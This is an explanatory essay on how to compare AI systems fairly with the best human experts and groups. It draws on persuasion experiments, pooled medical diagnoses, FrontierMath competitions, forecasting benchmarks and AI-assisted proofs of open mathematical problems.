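There are some signs that the experts could have done better. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, usually because the description was too vague, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% from the first ten hours of computing to the last ten, so they were still learning how to work with the system. But rejected proposals used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the test understated the experts' ability. The experts also could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, as many researchers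 now would.

The models had a disadvantage too, because less money was spent on each of their attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so equal spending would have allowed the model about 32 attempts for each human one.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, will arrive. One input is how fast AI's research taste improves as its general capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, increases. The original setting is a doubling about every 8 points on the index, but on TasteVal, taste has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. With the faster rate, the median forecast for ASI moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the estimated chance of ASI before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

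This shift depends on the growth rate, not on the multiplier of 2.3. If stronger experts had halved every model's multiplier, the rate would have been the same. Jaffe and Sherburn note that in practice the experts' skill could also affect the measured rate, but the forecast depends more on whether the trend continues and carries over to real research. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation. The date when models passed the experts is also fairly insensitive to the experts' skill. Multipliers have recently doubled every three months, so a baseline twice as strong would have delayed that date by about three months.

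### Debaters, canvassers and the best persuaders

Persuasion has professionals and competitions but no world ranking. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of persuader in typed conversations with strangers about British policy. They asked each stranger to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat.

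| Persuader | Number of people | Pay per hour, before bonuses | Preparation | Effect on opinion, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
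| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
| AI | – | – | – | 13 to 14 |

A tournament is a useful way to find top performers in a field that has no rankings. Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. These amateurs did about as well as the canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Recruiting people by testing them on the task can therefore work as well as recruiting them for relevant experience.

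All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, and had prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation as incentives. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

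Even so, the debaters and canvassers may not be the best humans at this task. Competitive debaters train mainly to speak in front of judges, and canvassers to talk to people in person, so neither group specialises in changing a stranger's mind in a typed chat of at most ten exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that friends or doctors might have more influence on people who already trust them.

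The format also favored the AI. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. A debater speaking at an ordinary pace could say well over 200 words in 95 seconds, so a spoken contest would remove much of this handicap. It might also change the result in other ways, since people cannot skim speech.

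In the typed format, the highest of the 318 individual estimates was 4 points below the AI's average. Hackenburg and colleagues used the variation among tournament winners to calculate that a new person of that standard would have a 0.09% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. A panel of 87 would be unlikely to include anyone that persuasive. But the same rate means about one in 1,100 people of that standard, or at least one in 11,000 of the population they came from, so a large country would have thousands of them. The calculation assumes that persuasiveness follows a normal curve far beyond the range of the people tested, so it cannot establish that such people exist, though the experiment cannot rule them out.

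The canvassers also competed with the AI on a task closer to their usual work, raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while 18 canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The canvassers therefore knew the cause well, but they don't usually raise money by asking for pennies by text.

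The AI's lead also depends on when researchers measure it. Among people who answered a follow-up survey after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

### Equal conditions or the best conditions for each side

One way to make a comparison fair is to give people and AI the same conditions, which also makes the result easier to explain. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and showed that its lead over the coached debaters came from how much it could write, not from arguing better at the same pace. Identical rules are also easy for other researchers to repeat, and they keep AI assistance out of the human score.

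No test can equalise time, money, information and tools all at once. In TasteVal, both sides had the same computing time, but the experts cost 32 times as much as the AI. In the diagnosis test, the doctors and the AI saw the same information about each patient, but a ban on looking things up probably disadvantaged the doctors more, because the AI had already learned from a vast amount of medical text.

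The alternative is to let each side work in the way that suits it best. Doctors would have their reference books, programmers would work on code they know, and persuaders would speak instead of typing. The AI would write as fast as it can and make as many attempts as the budget allows. This is closer to what a patient or an employer would get, but it is harder to standardise. People's best tools also increasingly include AI, and a doctor who consults the system under test is no longer an independent comparison.

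To test whether AI has passed the best humans, it is better to give each side its best conditions than to give both the same conditions, provided that the people get no help from AI. People who lose under a handicap might have won without it. A win for the AI is most convincing when the conditions favoured the humans, as the paid preparation and the choice of the best attempt did in TasteVal. Equal conditions are more useful in a second experiment, to find out where a lead comes from.

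By this standard, Microsoft's AI has a large lead over generalists working from memory. It scored about 40 percentage points higher than the best of the 21 doctors, so reference books alone might not close the gap. Testing specialists with their usual references on unpublished cases would show how much of the gap remains.

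## What groups achieve beyond their best member

The 21 doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis test had no colleagues to consult. A hospital can put several doctors on a difficult case, and together they may reach a diagnosis that none would have reached alone. How much a group adds depends partly on how its members combine their work.

A group can outperform its best member in three main ways. A best-of-n score counts a task as solved if any of n people, teams or attempts solved it. Pooling combines people's independent answers, for instance by voting or averaging. In a working group, people share information, divide up the task and correct each other's mistakes.

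A best-of-n score is useful only when someone can recognise the right answer. If nine doctors suggest nine different diseases and one of them is right, the group succeeds on a best-of-nine score, but the patient does not know which doctor to believe. A mathematician with nine attempted proofs, however, can check them and keep the one that works.

### The Lorge-Solomon formula

In 1955 the psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon proposed a standard for judging groups. They asked how often a group would solve a puzzle if its members gained nothing from working together, so that it succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone. If each of n people has a chance p of solving it, the group's chance is

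1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the same calculation as for the chance that a panel includes a top expert. If each person's chance of success, p, is 20%, the chance that all five people fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the group succeeds 67% of the time.

The formula assumes that people fail independently, but members of a real group often fail on the same problems. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle in one half of a set and no chance with the other half, which needs a method that nobody in the group has learned. Each person still solves 20% on average, but five people together solve only 46%, and adding members with the same training could never raise that above 50%. Poor coordination can lower a group's score further. A member may find the answer and fail to persuade the others, or several members may spend their time on the same unworkable approach.

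Repeated attempts by one AI model also tend to fail on the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two models on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been independent, four attempts would have solved 96%, but when one attempt failed, all four failed about 70% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

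### Pooling independent answers

A group can do better than its best member if the members make different mistakes. If three doctors diagnose the same three patients and each gets a different patient wrong, every doctor is right about two patients, but the majority is right about all three. If they all get the same patient wrong, the majority is also right about only two.

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested pooled diagnoses on 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where doctors and medical students practise. Most of the 2,069 users were doctors in training, and a fifth were students. Each user independently ranked possible diagnoses for a case. To pool these lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point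 for each third. They counted a person or group as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, while the pooled answers of two people were right 75% of the time, those of five 80% and those of nine 85.6%. Groups also outperformed specialists on 166 cases in the specialists' own fields. Specialists working alone scored 66.3%, pairs of non-specialists 77.7% and groups of nine 85.5%.

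Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* that the scoring gave the pools some unfair help. Barnett and colleagues merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for wrong ones, which split the support for wrong answers. The people matching the names also knew which diagnosis was correct. Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed 1,333 of the cases with a program that matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary. Individuals scored 46% and groups of ten scored 76%. Both figures are lower than before, probably because the program accepted only exact matches, but the gain of 30 percentage points shows that the benefit of pooling did not come from the faulty scoring.

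Neither study shows that a group beats its best member, because both compared groups with the average individual. More than a third of Barnett and colleagues' users solved only one case, far too few to identify the best diagnosticians. Seniority isn't a reliable way to identify them either. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) formed simulated groups from 260 British general practitioners who had diagnosed written cases and 30 who had examined actors playing patients. The most common diagnosis in a group was consistently more accurate than the average doctor's, and the advantage grew with group size. Following the doctor with the most years of experience generally lowered accuracy.

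Pooling did not help with every patient, and it can make a common mistake more likely. When a case has only two plausible diagnoses and each doctor has a 60% chance of choosing the right one, a majority of nine independent doctors is right 73% of the time. If a misleading symptom reduces each doctor's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. The best-of-nine score for the misleading case would still be 99%, so it can greatly overstate the performance of a group that has to settle on one answer.

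### Working together

A larger group is more likely to include a strong member, so it can beat the average person even if cooperation adds nothing. To find out whether cooperation helps, researchers have to compare a cooperating group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) made this comparison with a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. In each round, participants proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then made a guess about the code and learned whether it was right.

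Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of individuals working alone. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The groups of three to five also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more at once. For example, if the ten letters stand for the numbers 0 to 9, they add up to 45, so the answer to that sum, given in letters, reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5.

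Such puzzles suit groups because a member with a good idea can prove it to the others. When members cannot tell who is right, a group may do worse than its best member. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays and asked which one contained a faint target. Each person answered alone, and pairs who disagreed discussed it and chose a joint answer. Pairs with similar visual sensitivity outperformed their better member, but pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member.

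Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which people tell each other how confident they feel, without allowing for one of them being a worse judge. If the two people's sensitivities are a and b, the pair's sensitivity is

(a + b)/√2.

In this model, two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the stronger member alone. The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker member has at least 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

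### The FrontierMath competition

The FrontierMath competition that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 produced both team scores and a best-of-eight score. Each of the eight teams had four or five people, and most had roughly equal numbers of subject experts and undergraduates. Teams could write code but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

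Epoch AI chose 23 problems to suit the participants, because it wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Seven were general problems that strong undergraduates could attempt. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. These counted for twice as many points in the contest, which offered prizes of up to $1,000. The table gives the unweighted share of problems solved.

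| | Competition problems | Reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Solved by at least one of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | about 37% |

The individual teams scored between 13% and 26%, and the model's score fell within that range. Each of the five problems the model solved was also solved by at least one team.

The 35% figure resembles what AI researchers call "pass@8", which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's eight attempts succeeds. Comparing it with o4-mini's score therefore gives people eight attempts and the model only one. But the 19% average probably understates what a team with the right knowledge could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore estimates human performance on these problems at about 20% to 30%.

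The teams also solved far fewer problems than the Lorge-Solomon formula predicts. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams would have solved 81% of the problems between them. They solved eight of the 23. On average, more than four teams solved each of those eight, and no team solved any of the other 15, so adding more teams of the same kind might have helped little. Extra time could have helped, because even if team members worked separately, they had at most about an hour of one person's time per problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours.

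Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would score on the full benchmark. About 70% of the competition problems were at research level, compared with 40% of the full set, so Epoch AI gave the easier problems more weight, which raised the human scores to about 30% and 52%. But the same calculation gives o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice the 19% it scored on the full benchmark, possibly because the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their level. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%. Epoch AI's preferred range for the human baseline, 30% to 50%, may therefore be too high for teams under these conditions.

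AI has since passed all of these figures. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3, the levels used in the competition. On the harder tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores aren't exactly comparable with those from 2025, because Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Even so, AI is now ahead whether it is compared with an average team or the best of eight. However, mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers, so the profession as a whole can solve far more of them than any team did in an afternoon.

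### Superforecasters

In forecasting, AI is usually compared with a group of people. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. But recent AI research uses "superforecaster-level" to mean the combined forecast of several experts, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, so a model can fall short of that level and still be better than a typical superforecaster working alone.

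Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If two people give an event chances of 60% and 90% and it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. An averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the average of its members' scores, and it has a better one whenever they disagree. The 90% forecaster still beat the pool on this event, but the same person is rarely closest every time, so over many questions a pool can finish ahead of all its members.

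The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. In 2024 the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.096, where lower is better, according to Lee and colleagues. The median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, about the same as the best AI model in the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

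A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the benchmark, objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair. The objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that employs superforecasters, argues that the benchmark is unfair to people because its human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites experimental evidence that teams do better than individuals. The benchmark therefore measures a pool of superforecasters, which may be less accurate than the same people working together. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges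 that the comparison relies on extrapolating the 2024 results and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction-market price, which pools the judgements of the people betting on the event. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 and found that none had clearly beaten the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A model can do well on these questions by copying the market. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

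Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids an outdated baseline by giving people and AI the same new questions. It compares the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of ten leading bots, using the median for yes-or-no questions. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, −0.26, which is far too close to zero to show which team was better.

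The professionals did better in an individual ranking, where four of the ten beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, another contest between individual entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The two contests are hard to compare because they involved different questions and different people, but both show that a tie between pooled teams doesn't imply a tie between individuals.

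Pooling more forecasts does not always help. Wilson also pooled all 274 bots in the summer tournament, and they scored −12.08, far below the ten best. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51. Pools of two to ten bots scored around −2, and pools of 30 or more did clearly worse than that. Pooling helps when members make different mistakes, but weak members can cancel out that benefit.

### Kasparov versus the World

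In 1999 Microsoft organised an online chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the "World" team. They had a day to vote on each move, and the team played the most popular choice. Four young players, among them Irina Krush and Étienne Bacrot, recommended moves, and participants discussed them in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

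The World played far better than most of its voters could have alone, and Kasparov later said that he had never put so much effort into a game. But voting gave people who had not followed the analysis as much influence as those who had. At move 58, Krush's recommendation did not reach the voters in time and they chose a different move, although later analysis suggests the position was already lost. The World also had to plan in public, and Kasparov admitted to reading the forum.

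Kasparov was not on the World team, so its defeat does not show that it was weaker than its own best member. Bacrot, the highest-rated adviser, was roughly 250 Elo points below Kasparov, which implies an expected score of about 0.19 against him. The World could have been considerably stronger than Bacrot and still have lost. But the defeat does show that tens of thousands of people with plenty of time do not necessarily beat one exceptional individual. A smaller team of elite grandmasters, with a better way to settle disagreements, would have been a stronger test of what people can achieve together.

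### Matching human groups to AI attempts

A comparison of ability is fairest when people and AI have the same number of attempts and combine them in the same way.

| AI result | Matching human result |
|---|---|
| One run that gives one answer | One person's answer |
| Several runs, counted as a success if any succeeds | The best-of-n score of the same number of people working separately |
| Several runs pooled into one answer | The pooled answer of the same number of people |
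| A team of AI agents that share information and divide the work | A human team that can do the same, with comparable time and resources |

By this standard, o4-mini's 22% on the FrontierMath problems should be compared with the score of one mathematician working alone, which the competition did not measure. The average of 19% came from teams of four or five, so the model did better than its narrow lead suggests. The 35% figure should be compared with eight attempts by the model, though eight runs of one model may vary less than eight teams of different people, and a mixture of models might be a closer match.

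Counting runs is misleading when one run contains many attempts, as Cassi's combined forecasts do. Attempts can also be compared by cost. In the TasteVal research test, one attempt by an expert cost about as much as 32 by the best model. Someone who wants to know whether the model is a better researcher than the expert should compare one attempt by each. An employer deciding how to spend a budget would care more about the best of the model's 32 attempts, as long as someone could tell which was best.

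A team of AI agents should be compared with a human team. So should any AI that is claimed to have reached the level of an expert committee, which is a step on some scales of AI capability. On open research problems, the right comparison may be a whole field of researchers.

A hacking contest in November 2025 came close to a fair match between teams of people using AI and teams without it. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that both groups faced the same 36 challenges. Across all entrants, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. One human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

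That result is a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. A repeat would also be harder to arrange, because 17 of the top 25 teams in the organiser's main 2026 contest had AI agents, which leaves fewer strong all-human teams to set a baseline.

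## Comparing AI with the accumulated work of a field

A whole field cannot take a test, but its open problems, the questions that specialists have posed and nobody has yet answered, show how far it has progressed. An AI system that solves one has done something the entire field had not done by that date. In this sense, djbinder (2026) is right to describe frontier AI in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* as "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems".

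Solving one open problem is weak evidence that an AI system surpasses a whole field, because anyone who solves an open problem succeeds where everyone who tried before failed. In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved a 1957 conjecture about many-dimensional shapes, but that did not make him better than all other geometers combined. He built on their work, as AI systems build on the published work they learned from. The number of problems AI has solved, however, has no human precedent. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of results from one model, in fields from number theory to computer science.

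An AI's solution to an open problem is stronger evidence that it has exceeded a field's collective capacity when many capable people have tried the problem and failed. If the field has neglected the problem, its record may be far below what people could have done with more effort.

### How hard people have tried

Mathematicians rarely record the hours they spend on a problem. The usual signs of effort are the problem's age, the number of serious attempts, the partial results, any prizes, and the reputations of the people who tried to solve it.

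A simple model shows why the amount of effort matters. Suppose that each person-year of work has the same small chance of solving a problem. By the same arithmetic as for an expert panel, after E person-years of failure we can be 95% confident that this chance is at most about 3/E. After 300 person-years without a solution, people should therefore need at least another 100 on average, whereas after only three, one more might be enough.

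The model is crude, because new tools can suddenly make an old problem easier. It also overstates the difficulty of problems chosen because they are still open. If 1,000 equally hard problems each get enough work for a 95% chance of a solution, about 50 will still be open and will look exceptionally hard.

How long a problem has been open is weak evidence of how much work has gone into solving it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left 1,179 conjectures, too many for specialists to study each one closely. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped solve around 100 of them by February, at first by searching the literature for existing solutions to similar problems.

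People may also have worked hard in the wrong direction. Decades of attempts to prove a conjecture are little evidence that a counterexample is hard to find. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, nearly 80 years later. According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America, the model's main contributions were to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known methods until one worked. The number theorist Will Sawin then improved the result.

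The Jacobian conjecture, about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, is a similar case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it for three or more dimensions with a formula that fits in one social media post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a 2017 comment that a smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample. The counterexample did not require a long new theory, though a short answer can still be hard to find.

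### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of his zeta function all lie on one line. If this hypothesis is true, it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard estimate of the number of primes below x would then be off by at most √x × ln x / (8π), for x above 2,657. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate of that number would be off by at most about 550.

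On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it is 17 million lines long. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

Few problems have attracted as much human effort. The hypothesis was open for 167 years and has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* mentions hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if it were true. These works show that many experts knew how important a proof would be, though they were not attempts to find one.

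The proof was joint work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains that he chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks and that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof. The result therefore shows that one expert with AI went further than the field had, but it does not show that Claude could have done so alone.

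People might soon have proved the hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages after working on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's former thesis adviser, judged the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it is not fit for submission.

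If Masullo's draft is correct, AI may have brought the proof forward by only a few years, a much smaller difference than forecasters would have expected. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that even with AI's help, a proof might not come until 2050.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, is also evidence of unused human capacity. OpenAI's model proved it in October, and Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many ideas people had toyed with but had not managed to combine. At first sight, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was very different.

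### Two problems in optimization

Linear programming means finding the best choice under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements. The permitted choices form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, and a best choice, if one exists, can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

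In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that on a shape with n faces in d dimensions, it always takes at most n − d steps along edges to get from any corner to any other. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, so the limit is three steps, which is the distance between opposite corners. In 2010 Santos found a counterexample with 86 faces in 43 dimensions, where getting between two of the corners takes at least 44 steps, one more than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which the limit is some fixed polynomial in n and d.

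Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that people tried both to prove and to disprove the conjecture because experts disagreed about whether it was true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online group project in 2010 to settle it. People were still making progress in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* proved a weaker version, for paths that may cut through the inside of the shape.

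On 24 November OpenAI released a 57-page proof, produced by an internal model, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The proof has been checked in Lean. The smallest shape it constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have found this counterexample by testing shapes on a computer. Huiberts got the figure for the number of dimensions from an AI system.

The same release included a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that computers can solve every linear program reasonably fast, but his method needs more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether such an algorithm exists is essentially one of the 18 problems for the next century that Stephen Smale listed in 1998. Huiberts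 considers this and the Hirsch problem the two big open questions in optimization.

Kalai ran two such group projects, one on the Hirsch problem and one on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in families of sets. OpenAI's models have now solved both problems, disproving the first conjecture and proving the second. This is a fairly direct comparison with organised human effort, though the participants were volunteers and the projects took place in 2010 and 2015–16. It is unclear how much people contributed to OpenAI's work on the Hirsch problem. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the company did not disclose the computing time, the instructions to the model or how much its researchers steered the work.

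### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and simple methods take about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

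Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This refuted both hypotheses, which ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small. The practical gain is tiny because, for a list of a million numbers, n² is only 1.1% larger than n^1.9992, and any extra overhead in the new method would cancel the saving.

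Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened. The AI's part is clearer here than in the Riemann proof, because the model found the central argument.

The human effort is harder to judge. Researchers had found faster methods before, but their savings grew more slowly than any power of n. Once a field adopts a hypothesis as a working assumption, its members have more reason to build on it than to try to refute it. These refutations are therefore probably weaker evidence about the limits of human ability than the Riemann proof, where mathematicians knew that success would make them famous.

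### Tasks with a known human cost

Formal verification, or mathematically proving that software behaves as it should, has better records of human effort. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

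A typical result from Claude's project covers less than the seL4 proof, so it would be wrong to multiply 123 by 20 and credit Claude with 2,460 person-years of work. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does everything its specification requires. Claude's result for one library shows only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program that meets this standard can still give wrong answers.

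The human figure of 20 person-years also includes about nine that, by the seL4 team's count, went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. A fair comparison would have experts use today's tools to prove the same properties for a random sample of the 123 libraries. Asking Claude to verify seL4 again would be less informative, because the existing proof is public and Claude may have learned from it.

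Years spent on an open problem are an even rougher measure. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions Jake Boggan, who had worked for 24 years on a conjecture that OpenAI's model proved. The model used an average of about three hours of computing per solution. But the 24 years could have been full-time work or occasional evenings, and the three-hour average excludes the problems the model failed to solve.

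### Counting the failures

Developers announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour online that it had tried about 500. If so, the success rate was 2%, and each solution cost up to $100,000 including failed attempts.

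WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) describes an open letter in which mathematicians raised concerns about using solved open problems as an AI benchmark. The advisory group published recommendations a few days after OpenAI set it up. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) asks laboratories to explain how they chose their problems and to report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

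OpenAI said with its October release that its model had tried about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model still used only about 32 hours of computing per family of results.

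A success rate is most informative when someone else fixed the list of problems beforehand. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in May. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set ten research questions and gave entrants a week to solve them with AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models' judgements to rank problems by importance.

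| List | Who chose the problems | Solved by AI or with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize Problems | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | 2 of the 6 still open at the start of 2026 |
| First Proof, February 2026 | Mathematicians outside the AI companies | More than half of 10 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Erdős posed them | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
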